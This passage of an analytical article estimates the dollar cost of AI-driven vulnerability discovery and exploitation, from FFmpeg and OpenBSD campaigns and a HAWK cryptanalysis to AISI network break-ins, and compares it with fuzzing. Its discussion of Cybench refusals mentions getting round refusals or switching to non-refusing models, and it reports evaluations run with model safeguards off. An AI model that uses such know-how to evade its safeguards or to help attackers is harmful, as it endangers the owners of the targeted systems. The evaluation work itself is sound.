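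Token prices could explain half or more of the difference. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6. depthfirst had no access to Mythos and used models that were already on sale. If it paid about the Opus price, the same number of tokens would have cost $2,000 instead of $10,000, and only the remaining factor of two would come from a more efficient agent.

The scaffolds also differed. Anthropic used a container and a one-paragraph prompt. depthfirst used its commercial product, which finds where an attacker's data can enter a program and then follows that data through the code. The $1,000 excludes the cost of building that product.

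The order of the searches also affects the comparison. Google's Big Sleep team, which disclosed 13 vulnerabilities, and then Anthropic had already searched FFmpeg before depthfirst did. Those searches had presumably removed some of the easier flaws, so depthfirst's result is more impressive than the ratio suggests. But depthfirst knew about both searches and set out partly to see whether its agent could rediscover their results, and published flaws are useful hints about which parts of a program are weak. Anthropic may even have already found some of the 21 flaws, since Carlini and colleagues had many FFmpeg findings still awaiting disclosure in April. Those flaws would still count as zero-days because FFmpeg's developers didn't know about them.

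It seems safe to conclude that finding memory errors in FFmpeg had become cheap by June, at under $50 each in computing costs. These two campaigns aren't enough to establish how quickly it became cheap.

### July 2026: $100,000 for one attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US government standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a faster way to recover a HAWK user's secret key. The work took about 60 hours and cost an estimated $100,000 at customer prices. One researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional guidance, mostly on project management.

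The flaw is in HAWK's mathematics rather than in a program, so it is a software vulnerability only in a loose sense. The model found a symmetry in the structure HAWK relies on, which cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break and nobody had deployed HAWK, so an attacker would have gained nothing for the $100,000. The people evaluating HAWK as a possible standard did learn of a serious weakness before anyone relied on it.

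The attack was fairly easy to check because its code can be run. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the code takes a few hours to break a deliberately weakened challenge version made by HAWK's designers. Anthropic sent the designers the attack in June, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) publicly acknowledged the weakness.

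A second result from the same project also cost $100,000 to produce, but it cost far more to check than the first. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. Nobody can test the attack by running it, because it needs 2^105 chosen messages. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning the cryptography, validating the argument and writing the paper. If they spent 300 hours at the same $100 to $250 an hour, their work cost $30,000 to $75,000 on top of the $100,000.

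Both figures are the cost of a success. Anthropic mentions smaller improvements against other ciphers but gives no costs for them, so the average cost per worthwhile result could be well above or below $100,000.

### August to December 2026

The most direct evidence of a falling cost comes from a test that kept the target the same. *The falling cost of a hack* describes the test, which Xint's researchers ran on seven publicly available models. Xint is a security product from Theori, the company that finished third in DARPA's contest. The models had to find a critical zero-day in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in their training data. The best of the earliest models ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 and did not find it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

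The cost fell tenfold in about two months, and the comparison isn't complicated, as FFmpeg's is, by who searched what first. But it reflects only one flaw, chosen by a company that sells automated searches. Xint's summary gives a single cost for each date and no success rate. If the September model finds the flaw in one run out of five, its expected cost per success is closer to $21. The $350 search found nothing, so it shows only that success would have cost more. The testers also knew that V8 contained a critical flaw, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of an unguided search.

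Other autumn campaigns have findings but no dollar figure. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 with fuzzing to find about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, more than 20 of which had CVE numbers. The team also found flaws in Apple's operating systems and in Windows drivers. Their account of one Linux flaw suggests that a token bill would have left out the cost of expert help. The agent worked out the cause of the crash by itself in several hours, but then spent two days failing to get an exploit past one of the kernel's defences. A human expert found a way past it, and the agent completed the rest.

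In November, Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use (*I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). The work took six hours. The tokens cost $0, but that figure excludes the value of Otto's time and whatever the providers spent running the models.

Only a small share of campaigns have a published cost. Another survey titled *SoK* (2026), on language models in vulnerability research, drew on about 2,600 public records that credit an AI system with a discovery.

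### The measured costs side by side

The table includes the OpenBSD campaign, whose cost per finding depends on how many findings "several dozen" means. The costs exclude the time people spent checking the findings, unless a row includes labour.

| Date | Target | Model | What the money covered | Cost per finding | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 15 known flaws, with descriptions | GPT-4 | Tokens | $8.80 per successful exploit | Researchers, by hand |
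| August 2025 | Open-source programs in DARPA's contest | Several | Tokens and machines, seven teams | $4,986 per distinct flaw | Contest scoring; real flaws went to maintainers |
| August 2025 | Ten web applications | GPT-5 | Tokens | $1.93 | The system's own validation agent |
| Spring 2026 | OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | All runs | $417–$833 per reported finding | A final copy of the model; human share unpublished |
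| Spring 2026 | FFmpeg | Mythos Preview | All runs, about $10,000 | Unknown, no count published | AddressSanitizer |
| 2026 | Nine OSS-Fuzz projects | Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Computing costs | $21, or $60 per flaw that maintainers confirmed | Researchers, then maintainers |
| May 2026 | WordPress plugins | Not named | Unclear | About $20 | Researchers, 30–60 minutes each |
| June 2026 | FFmpeg | Publicly available models | Computing costs | $48 | Reproducing inputs, then FFmpeg's developers |
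| July 2026 | HAWK signature scheme | Mythos Preview | Tokens | About $100,000 for one attack | Working code; HAWK's designers |
| July and September 2026 | One zero-day in V8 | Best available on each date | Model use | $43, then $4.24 | Testers knew the flaw in advance |
| November 2026 | One WordPress plugin | Two free models | Nothing | $0 and six hours of labour | The flaw received a CVE number |

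Only the two V8 costs can be compared directly over time, because the same company tested the same flaw both times. The FFmpeg campaigns also shared a target, but there is no count of findings for the first, so the change in cost per finding can't be calculated.

The costs for the nine OSS-Fuzz projects and depthfirst's FFmpeg search, $21 and $48, are close and can reasonably be compared. Both efforts looked for new memory errors in heavily fuzzed code and reproduced them by running the program, and neither cost includes human hours. OpenBSD's code is also old and well examined. At the Opus 4.6 token price, its range would drop to about $83 to $167, but that is per reported finding rather than per validated one. The WordPress study and the ten web applications covered similar software, but the unexplained $20 makes that comparison weak.

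The costs for the 2024 exploits, DARPA's contest and HAWK shouldn't be compared with any other cost in the table. The agent in the 2024 exploits was given a description of each flaw, the contest's cost covers seven searches of the same code, and HAWK is a piece of mathematics. A plot of all the costs by date would misleadingly show a rise from $1.93 in August 2025 to $100,000 in July 2026, while models were getting better and tokens cheaper.

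## What does cost show that success rates do not?

AI developers who test a model's hacking ability usually run it on a challenge a few dozen or a hundred times and publish the success rate, which is the share of runs that worked. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models on cyberattacks, argues for publishing a cost as well. A model with a low success rate may have the skill but show it only occasionally, in which case anyone who can afford more runs can keep trying until one works. Irregular points out that people read a low score as a lack of skill, as they would a student's.

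Irregular measures the expected cost per success, which includes the money spent on failed runs. The company gives two examples from its own challenges. In one, a leading model had to exploit a misused cryptographic scheme. In the other, it had to use a publicly known flaw and then move from machine to machine through a network. The last two rows of the table are calculated from Irregular's figures, as shown below.

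| | Cryptography | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost per run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Budget for a 50% chance of success | $156 (41 runs) | $683 (17 runs) |
| Budget for a 95% chance of success | $667 (175 runs) | $2,853 (71 runs) |

Even with a success rate of 1.7%, the challenge costs $224 to solve, which almost any criminal could afford. The network challenge has a higher success rate but costs four times as much to solve, so ranking the two by success rate would put the less affordable one first.

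### How many runs it takes

If each run succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, a success takes 1/p runs on average, and the expected cost is c/p. For the cryptography challenge, that is about 59 runs, or $224. Someone who budgets that amount still has more than a one-in-three chance of getting no successful run.

The chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

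1 − (1 − p)^n

To be 95% sure of at least one success, the chance that all n runs fail, (1 − p)^n, has to fall to 0.05. With p = 0.017, that takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.983) = 174.7 runs. Rounded up to 175, at $3.81 each, they cost $667. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, the budget for 95% confidence is about three times the expected cost when p is small.

The factor of three also helps interpret a search that found nothing. Suppose a tester spends S dollars on n runs and all of them fail. If the chance of success per run, p, were above 3/n, at least one run would have succeeded with more than 95% probability. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, which puts the expected cost above about S/3. After $10,000 of failed runs, the expected cost is probably more than $3,300. After $2 of failed runs, it is probably more than 67 cents, which rules out almost nothing. There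 is no matching upper limit, because the model may be unable to do the task at any price. Irregular uses the same two amounts to argue that anyone who reports an unsolved task should say how much they spent before stopping, including on tools and human help.

Estimates based on only a few successes are also very uncertain. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind its examples, but one success in 24 runs would give the 4.16% success rate. If so, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be between $190 and $38,000.

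All these formulas assume that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. The 2024 experiment with GPT-4, in which 40% of runs succeeded, allows a rough check. Under that assumption, GPT-4 would be expected to exploit 92% of the 15 flaws, or about 14, given five tries at each. It exploited 13.

The assumption is much less accurate when an average mixes easy tasks with impossible ones. A 5% success rate over 100 tasks could mean that the model has a 5% chance at each task, so twenty tries would usually be enough. It could also mean that the model always solves five tasks and never the other 95, in which case retrying wastes money. Testers can avoid this problem by calculating the expected cost separately for each task.

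### A success rate depends on its budget

Every test limits how long a model can run, and that limit affects the score. AISI raised its usual limit to 50 million tokens, and Irregular raised its to 1,000 steps. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the higher limits than older ones, so the choice of limit matters more than it used to.

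A model's success rate depends on how many tokens it is allowed to use. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of runs at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% on the same tasks at 50 million. A reader who sees only the first figure could conclude that the model is no threat. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on The Last Ones, but according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

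A higher success rate can also come with a higher cost per success. If every run used its full allowance, the model in AISI's illustration would need 40 million tokens per success at the lower limit (2 million divided by 0.05) and 167 million at the higher one. It would succeed six times as often but use about four times as many tokens per success. Real runs stop when they succeed, so the increase in tokens per success would be smaller. Even so, an attacker who can retry freely may do better with many short runs, except on tasks that only a long run can solve.

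Irregular's network challenge would probably have been cheaper with shorter runs. The average run cost $40.18, but the average successful run cost only $7.15, because failures used up all 1,000 permitted steps. If every success cost less than $10, stopping all runs at $10 would have kept the same successes and cut the expected cost from $965 to about $240. However, the tester could have found that limit only by comparing several limits, as AISI recommends.

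### When every run succeeds

Success rates stop separating models once the models pass every time. This happened in December 2026 with Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI had built. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes it as a company network with a security-reviewed design and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months on it and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

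GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. By success rate, the two models are equal. Their costs are well apart, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
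|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model did the same job for 61% less money. Time fell by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the saving came at least partly from needing less work and not just from a lower token price. (A model that runs faster would also save time, so the hours don't settle it.)

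A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty, so the true rate could be well below 100%. Even at 78%, though, the expected cost would be only about $215. A bigger uncertainty is that AISI's figures are medians, while expected cost depends on the mean, which a few very long runs could raise.

The $168 is also the cost of breaking into a network that had automated security controls but no security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but Thesis9 explains that they in effect started like an attacker who already has a foothold. Both models had the same advantages, so these conditions affect what $168 means for a real company much more than they affect the comparison between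 $168 and $429.

AISI could make success rates useful again by building a harder network, but that would take another few months of work. In the meantime, cost can still distinguish between models on the old network. Eventually cost will become less useful there too, because a model that does an easy job slightly more cheaply isn't necessarily better at a hard one.

The third model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The more AISI spent on those attempts, the more seriously we should take the failure, for the same reason that the S/3 bound rises with S.

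### More vulnerabilities or more money

Outside the laboratory, nobody has a success rate to report, so people tend to count vulnerabilities instead. The count rose steeply after Project Glasswing began in April 2026. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted CVEs of high or critical severity from 21 well-known organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. The monthly count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI later counted about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before Mythos Preview was about 490.

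Epoch AI argued in June that the count doesn't show the model was several times better at finding flaws than anything before it, because spending had risen too. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had started a similar programme called Daybreak. The number of findings is the money spent divided by the cost per finding. July's count was about five times the old record. If organizations spent five times as much on searching as they had in the month of the old record, the cost per finding had not changed. If they spent ten times as much, it had doubled.

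Nobody has published the total spending, so the cost per finding remains unknown. Anthropic has said that Glasswing identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. If the partners used every credit and paid for nothing else, each vulnerability cost at most $10,000 to find. That limit is too loose to show whether the model is any cheaper than its predecessors.

Epoch AI also found signs that earlier models were already good at this work. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw that someone else has found is easier than finding it. A better test was curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer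 saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one project, and the earlier scanners had presumably already found the easier flaws.

Epoch AI suspects that the model's real advantage in finding vulnerabilities is fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. A success rate could miss both, but the cost per validated finding would reflect them. They could matter a good deal where checking findings costs more than producing them.

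For writing exploits, success rates were enough to show that Mythos Preview was ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and estimated the lead at about seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Every model in those tests faced the same problems, a control that the CVE count lacks.

### A model that looked cheap because it refused

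Cost per success can mislead too. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) showed this by comparing models on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from professional competitions. To solve a puzzle, a model must break a small test system and submit the secret text hidden inside. Each model got three attempts at each of 39 puzzles, 117 attempts in all, and an attempt ended when its token bill reached a cap. Refusals counted as failures.

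| Model | Cap per attempt | Success rate | Refusals | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $1.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 | – |

Measuring cost is useful because models with similar success rates can differ in price. Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper DeepSeek setup both solved about 76% of the puzzles, but Opus cost three times as much per solve. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in AISI's network tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, at a little over half the cost per run.

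GPT-5.6 Sol's cost of $0.42 per solution, the lowest in the table, is roughly the cost of solving only the few puzzles it didn't refuse, which may well have been easier than the rest. Sol refused 90.6% of the attempts and solved all 11 of the others. The refusals added almost nothing to the cost because the test software ended an attempt at the first refusal. Someone who needed one of the other puzzles solved could not have bought a solution at that price, because trying again would mostly have led to more refusals.

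Refusals are also a poor guide to what a model can do. In July the researchers' account passed an identity check that OpenAI requires for some security work, and Sol's success rate in a new run was 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the date and OpenAI's systems had also changed. They also don't treat Fable 5's score of zero as evidence that it lacked the ability, because it refused every puzzle before using any tools.

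An attacker can try to get round a refusal, or switch to a model that doesn't refuse, such as DeepSeek v4 Flash. AISI tests with safeguards off, which removes the distortion from refusals. This measures the model's ability, but not what a member of the public could get from it. If safeguards are on, the cost per success should be reported with the refusal rate. Comparing models only on the puzzles that all of them attempted also helps.

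All the costs per solve in the table are probably about three times too high by Irregular's definition. Kassianik and colleagues averaged the three attempts, so they count solves out of 39, but the spending appears to cover all 117 attempts. If Opus 4.8's bill of $94.58 covered only 39 attempts, each would have averaged $2.43, which is above the $2.10 cap. Dividing by successful attempts, as Irregular does, gives about $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $0.14 for Sol. The comparisons between models hold because the same factor applies to every row, but the dollar figures need correcting before they can be compared with Irregular's.

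### The price of one more success

DeepSeek v4 Flash appears twice in the table because Kassianik and colleagues replayed its attempts and counted any that cost more than $0.80 as failures. Both rows come from the same attempts, so the comparison is unusually well controlled.

| Cap per attempt | Total cost | Puzzles solved | Average cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | $30.43 | 29.7 | $1.03 |
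| $2.10 | $48.88 | 33.7 | $1.45 |
| Difference | $18.45 | 4.0 | $4.61 |

Raising the cap increased the success rate by ten percentage points and the average cost per success only from $1.03 to $1.45. But the four additional solves took an extra $18.45, or about $4.60 each. This marginal cost, the cost of the next success, was more than four times the average at the lower cap. The estimate is rough, since the researchers' 95% interval for the gain, 4.3 to 17.1 percentage points, implies a marginal cost between about $2.80 and $11.

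Average and marginal costs are useful for different decisions. An attacker who needs just one way into any of many systems can stay at the low cap and collect the easy successes at about $1 each. A defender who wants to find every flaw in one program has to keep paying for the next one, which costs more than the average suggests. The average for a whole campaign can stay low even after further searching becomes prohibitively expensive, because it still includes the cheap early findings.

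The benefit of a larger budget depends on the model and the task. On Cybench, spending beyond $0.80 an attempt raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 18.8 points in an earlier run, but GPT-5.5's by only 2.6, because GPT-5.5 had already solved most of the tasks it could solve for less. Kassianik and colleagues had the models investigate recorded break-ins by searching through logs, as a company's security staff would. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, which is well within the noise. More searching didn't help once the model had missed the key evidence. AISI's rule that success grows with the logarithm of the budget comes from attack tasks, and it doesn't seem to apply to this kind of defence.

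### When the odds matter more than the money

Irregular recommends measuring expected cost when an attacker has limited means and can target many systems, try repeatedly and tolerate failure. These conditions mostly hold for vulnerability searches, whoever runs them. Anyone can download an open-source program and run a model on it a thousand times on their own machine, and the program's developers will never know about the failed attempts.

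An attacker breaking into a live system may not be able to keep retrying, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then close the way in. For a government's hackers, failure may also have legal or political consequences. Suppose one model succeeds in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each and another in 90% of runs at $1,000 each. The expected cost per success is $224 for the first and $1,111 for the second, so the first is more dangerous when measured by cost. But if the attacker gets only three attempts, the first model has a 5% chance of getting in and the second a 99.9% chance, so almost any attacker who cares about that target would pay for the second.

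The same thing happens without a fixed limit on attempts. If each failed run has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of getting in before that happens is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of being detected, the cheap model gets in about 15% of the time and the expensive one about 99% of the time. If that chance is 1%, the cheap model gets in 63% of the time. The choice between the two measures therefore depends heavily on how often defenders notice a failed attempt, and AISI's network tests did not measure this. The Last Ones had no penalty for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy did not test whether a model could avoid detection.

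Success rates are also needed for tasks that no model has solved, because a cost per success can't be calculated from zero successes. Irregular treats such a zero as a likely limit of the model's ability, provided the testers made a serious effort, and thinks the step from no successes to one matters more than it would appear to on a percentage scale. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol at finding zero-days in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on challenges rated easy, and from 17% to 39% on those rated hard. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, which Irregular calls Elite. A cost per success would add a lot to the percentages for the easy and hard challenges, but for the Elite ones testers can report only the zero and the amount they spent.

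## How does AI compare with fuzzing on cost?

An AI search saves money only if a fuzzer wouldn't have found the same flaws for less. A fuzzer can find crashes for a few cents each in code that nobody has fuzzed before. A new bug costs far more to find in code that Google has fuzzed for years, and AI has found flaws there for tens of dollars.

### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, such as small image files for a program that displays images. It changes some of the bytes in a seed at random, runs the program on the result, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times a second. Most fuzzers are also coverage-guided, which means they record which branches of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer saves it as another seed to change further.

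This feedback greatly reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program accepts a file only if it begins with three particular bytes. A fuzzer that had to guess all three at once would need about 16.7 million tries (256^3). If the program checks the bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can save an input that gets the first byte right and then work on the next. That takes about 768 tries (3 × 256), plus those that change other parts of the file. When AddressSanitizer detects a memory error, the fuzzer saves the input that caused it.

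Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost into a one-time setup cost, a cost for each input tested and a cost for handling each bug. Testing an input takes a few milliseconds of processor time, which costs almost nothing. Setup is mostly labour, because a library can't run by itself and someone has to write a test program, called a harness, for each component. *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, lists the steps as reading the documentation to learn how to call the functions, writing the harness, and configuring the tools that detect memory errors. Someone also has to analyse each crash, check whether it is a duplicate and write a report.

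Setting up a fuzzing campaign tailored to one library used to take a skilled researcher weeks, according to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026). At the $100 to $250 an hour used earlier for experts' time, two weeks of that work costs $8,000 to $20,000 before any testing starts.

### What OSS-Fuzz has found

Since 2016, Google has paid for the processor time to fuzz many open-source projects through its OSS-Fuzz service. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was testing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities, in 47 projects. Google (2024) reported a total of over 11,000 vulnerabilities by late 2024. The service covered 1,320 projects in August 2025, according to Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) in *Raise or Check?* They also cite an earlier study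 in which developers typically fixed a bug within two days of detecting it, but the median time from introduction to fix was 324 days.

Some of these projects get very little testing. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that GStreamer, which handles media files on many Linux desktops, had only two harnesses after seven years in the service, and they reached about 19% of its code. A GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. By contrast, the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage, and the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses. Google's free machines don't remove this difference, because people still have to write the harnesses and notice when they stop working.

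### Why doubling the machines finds few new bugs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the effect of running the same fuzzer on more machines. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, including 263 from OSS-Fuzz and a standard set of 25 with known vulnerabilities. The experiments used more than four years of processor time.

"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" found that using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities in the standard set from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. Finding new vulnerabilities costs much more. The number of additional vulnerabilities found in a fixed time grew only with the logarithm of the number of machines, so each new one might take twice as many machines as the last.

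Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines from records of single-machine runs. They divided all the times by 512, as if the machines shared every discovery instantly. The faster rediscovery follows almost entirely from that assumption, but the slow growth in new bugs is a real observation because it depends on how discoveries were spread over time in the original runs.

The explanation is that some bugs are much easier to hit than others. If a random input has a chance p_i of triggering bug i, the earlier formula for at least one success in n runs also gives the chance that n inputs find that bug. Adding this up over all the bugs gives the expected number found:

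S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

If each input has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug, a fuzzer needs a million inputs on average to find it. At a thousand inputs a second, that takes about 17 minutes on one machine and about eight on two.

Suppose a program has one bug that takes a million inputs to find, one that takes two million, one that takes four million, and so on. The fuzzer then finds about one more bug each time the number of inputs doubles. If the search has cost $100 so far, the next bug costs another $100, the one after that $200, and the one after that $400. Finding ten more brings the total to $102,400, half of it spent on the last bug. If all the bugs were equally hard to find, doubling the inputs would nearly double the number found until few were left. The law therefore depends on the mix of bugs, and Böhme and Falk take their results as evidence that real programs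 have a few easy ones and many rare ones.

A defender who fuzzes heavily can therefore leave very little for an attacker with the same fuzzer. In Böhme and Falk's example, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so Google uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five more and fixes them. An attacker would need 100 times as many machines again, or 250 million, to find another five. With only twice Google's number, the attacker would expect to find about 0.75 of a bug. (Böhme and Falk give a 15% chance of finding one, but 15% appears to be log 2 / log 100, which still has to be multiplied by the five bugs.)

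*UltraFuzz* (2020) disputes the law because its well-coordinated machines sped up fuzzing more than in proportion to their number. That makes fuzzing cheaper but doesn't remove the diminishing returns. Even if ten machines do the work of twenty, finding each new bug still requires multiplying the number of machines.

Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest, tested whether more computing would help a fuzzer called Jazzer find more vulnerabilities in Java programs. Its *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* compares 3 processor cores running for 12 hours per target with 50 cores running for 24 hours, which is 33 times as much computing. The extra computing didn't help much, because the hard vulnerabilities needed structured, meaningful inputs that random changes couldn't produce.

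### From processor-hours to dollars

*Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) describes a campaign in enough detail to estimate its cost. The researchers automatically prepared 5,467 programs from Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and ran two fuzzers on them, each for three days on 30 cores:

2 × 30 × 72 = 4,320 core-hours

One fuzzing campaign found 4,908 distinct crashes in 675 programs. At an assumed cloud price of $0.05 per core-hour, it cost $216, or 4.4 cents per crash. Actual prices vary with the machine and the discount.

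Those crashes are only candidate reports, because nobody had worked out which of them an attacker could use. The researchers asked the Ubuntu and Debian maintainers for an automated way to do this and learned that none existed. At $50 per report, the bottom of the range that Pesoli and colleagues assumed for Firefox, checking all 4,908 would cost $245,400, over a thousand times the computing bill.

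The researchers also chose easy targets. They fuzzed each program for an average of about 47 minutes of processor time and left out libraries, which usually need handwritten harnesses. They didn't repeat the campaign on OSS-Fuzz programs because they thought a few more days of fuzzing would be very unlikely to find anything new there.

Böhme and Falk's paper allows a rough cost estimate for heavily fuzzed code. Google had used more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and found about 27,000 bugs in Chrome and open-source projects. Over three years, 25,000 machines run for 657 million hours, or about 24,300 hours per bug. If each machine cost $0.05 an hour, a bug cost about $1,200. If a quarter of the bugs were vulnerabilities, as in the first months of OSS-Fuzz, each vulnerability cost nearly $5,000. These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, since a machine may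 have many cores and Google may not have had all of them running the whole time. They are also averages, and the later bugs presumably cost much more than the early ones.

Kato and colleagues give a newer, lower figure, but for a narrower case. They simulated giving projects extra fuzzing after risky changes to the code, and their best strategy used 91.6 extra sessions per vulnerability. If a session means one core for a day, that is about $110. But OSS-Fuzz had already found all the vulnerabilities in the simulation, so the extra fuzzing would only have found them sooner.

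### What AI found in fuzzed code

The most comparable AI figure is from *Revelio*, which found confirmed security flaws in nine OSS-Fuzz projects at a cost of $21 each. On the rough estimate above, Google's fuzzing cost about 200 times as much per vulnerability. Two of the flaws *Revelio* found had been there for almost ten years. OpenSSL also still had many undiscovered vulnerabilities, despite its 139 harnesses. Schneier, in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the startup AISLE, whose AI system found all twelve of the zero-days that OpenSSL announced in January 2026.

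This comparison favours AI because fuzzers had already found the bugs that were easy for them, while those that were easy for a model remained. GitHub gives an example of web server code that divides by zero if one field in a request is exactly 4,312. A fuzzer ran that function 1,910 times without hitting that value, but a careful reader can work it out from the formula. Mythos Preview found the old FFmpeg flaw in a line that automated tests had run five million times, according to Anthropic.

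Other flaws are practically impossible for a fuzzer to find. One in the library libxml2 needs an input larger than 2 gigabytes, but the fuzzer AFL limits inputs to 1 megabyte. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, and fuzzers usually give up on an input in well under a second. Fuzzers that look for crashes also miss mistakes in permissions, because those don't cause crashes. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* reports that the company's AI tool is very effective at finding these mistakes.

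Fuzzing provides better proof that a flaw is real. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero false-positive rate, whereas AI agents that only read code often report flaws that aren't real. Revelio avoids many of these false reports because it reports a memory error only after making the program fail. A crash can still mislead if the harness calls a library in a way that no real program would.

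Kilian and Ingram, who work at Google, also argue that most projects can't afford to scan large codebases continuously with the strongest models. At Revelio's cost of $18 to $46 per project with cheaper models, daily scans would cost $6,570 to $16,790 a year. Monthly scans would cost $216 to $552 a year, which many projects could afford. OSS-Fuzz charges its projects nothing, but they supply their own labour.

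### Models that write the harnesses

A project can also use a model to set up a fuzzer, which then does the searching. The model does setup work that used to take an expert weeks, and the fuzzer tests each input for a tiny fraction of a cent. Google's early version of this approach used models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz. SC Media reported that by November 2024, these harnesses had extended coverage to 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects and found 26 vulnerabilities.

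The finalists in DARPA's 2025 contest combined AI with conventional tools in different ways. Team Atlanta's system paired AI agents with a fuzzer. Theori's used conventional code-analysis tools to flag thousands of suspected bugs and AI agents to pick out the real ones, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025).

In 2026 models began to do more of the fuzzing set-up alone. Trail of Bits gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the goal of finding a dangerous class of bug in zlib, a widely used compression library, without telling it how. The model rejected reading such well-reviewed code as a poor use of tokens and built a fuzzing campaign instead, with harnesses for a dozen parts of the library. OSS-Fuzz already had a harness for zlib, but the model's best one found bugs that appear only when the operating system can't accept data fast enough. The model also dismissed a real crash because an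 ordinary program would almost never trigger it. Trail of Bits published neither the token bill nor the number of findings, so only the saving in labour is clear.

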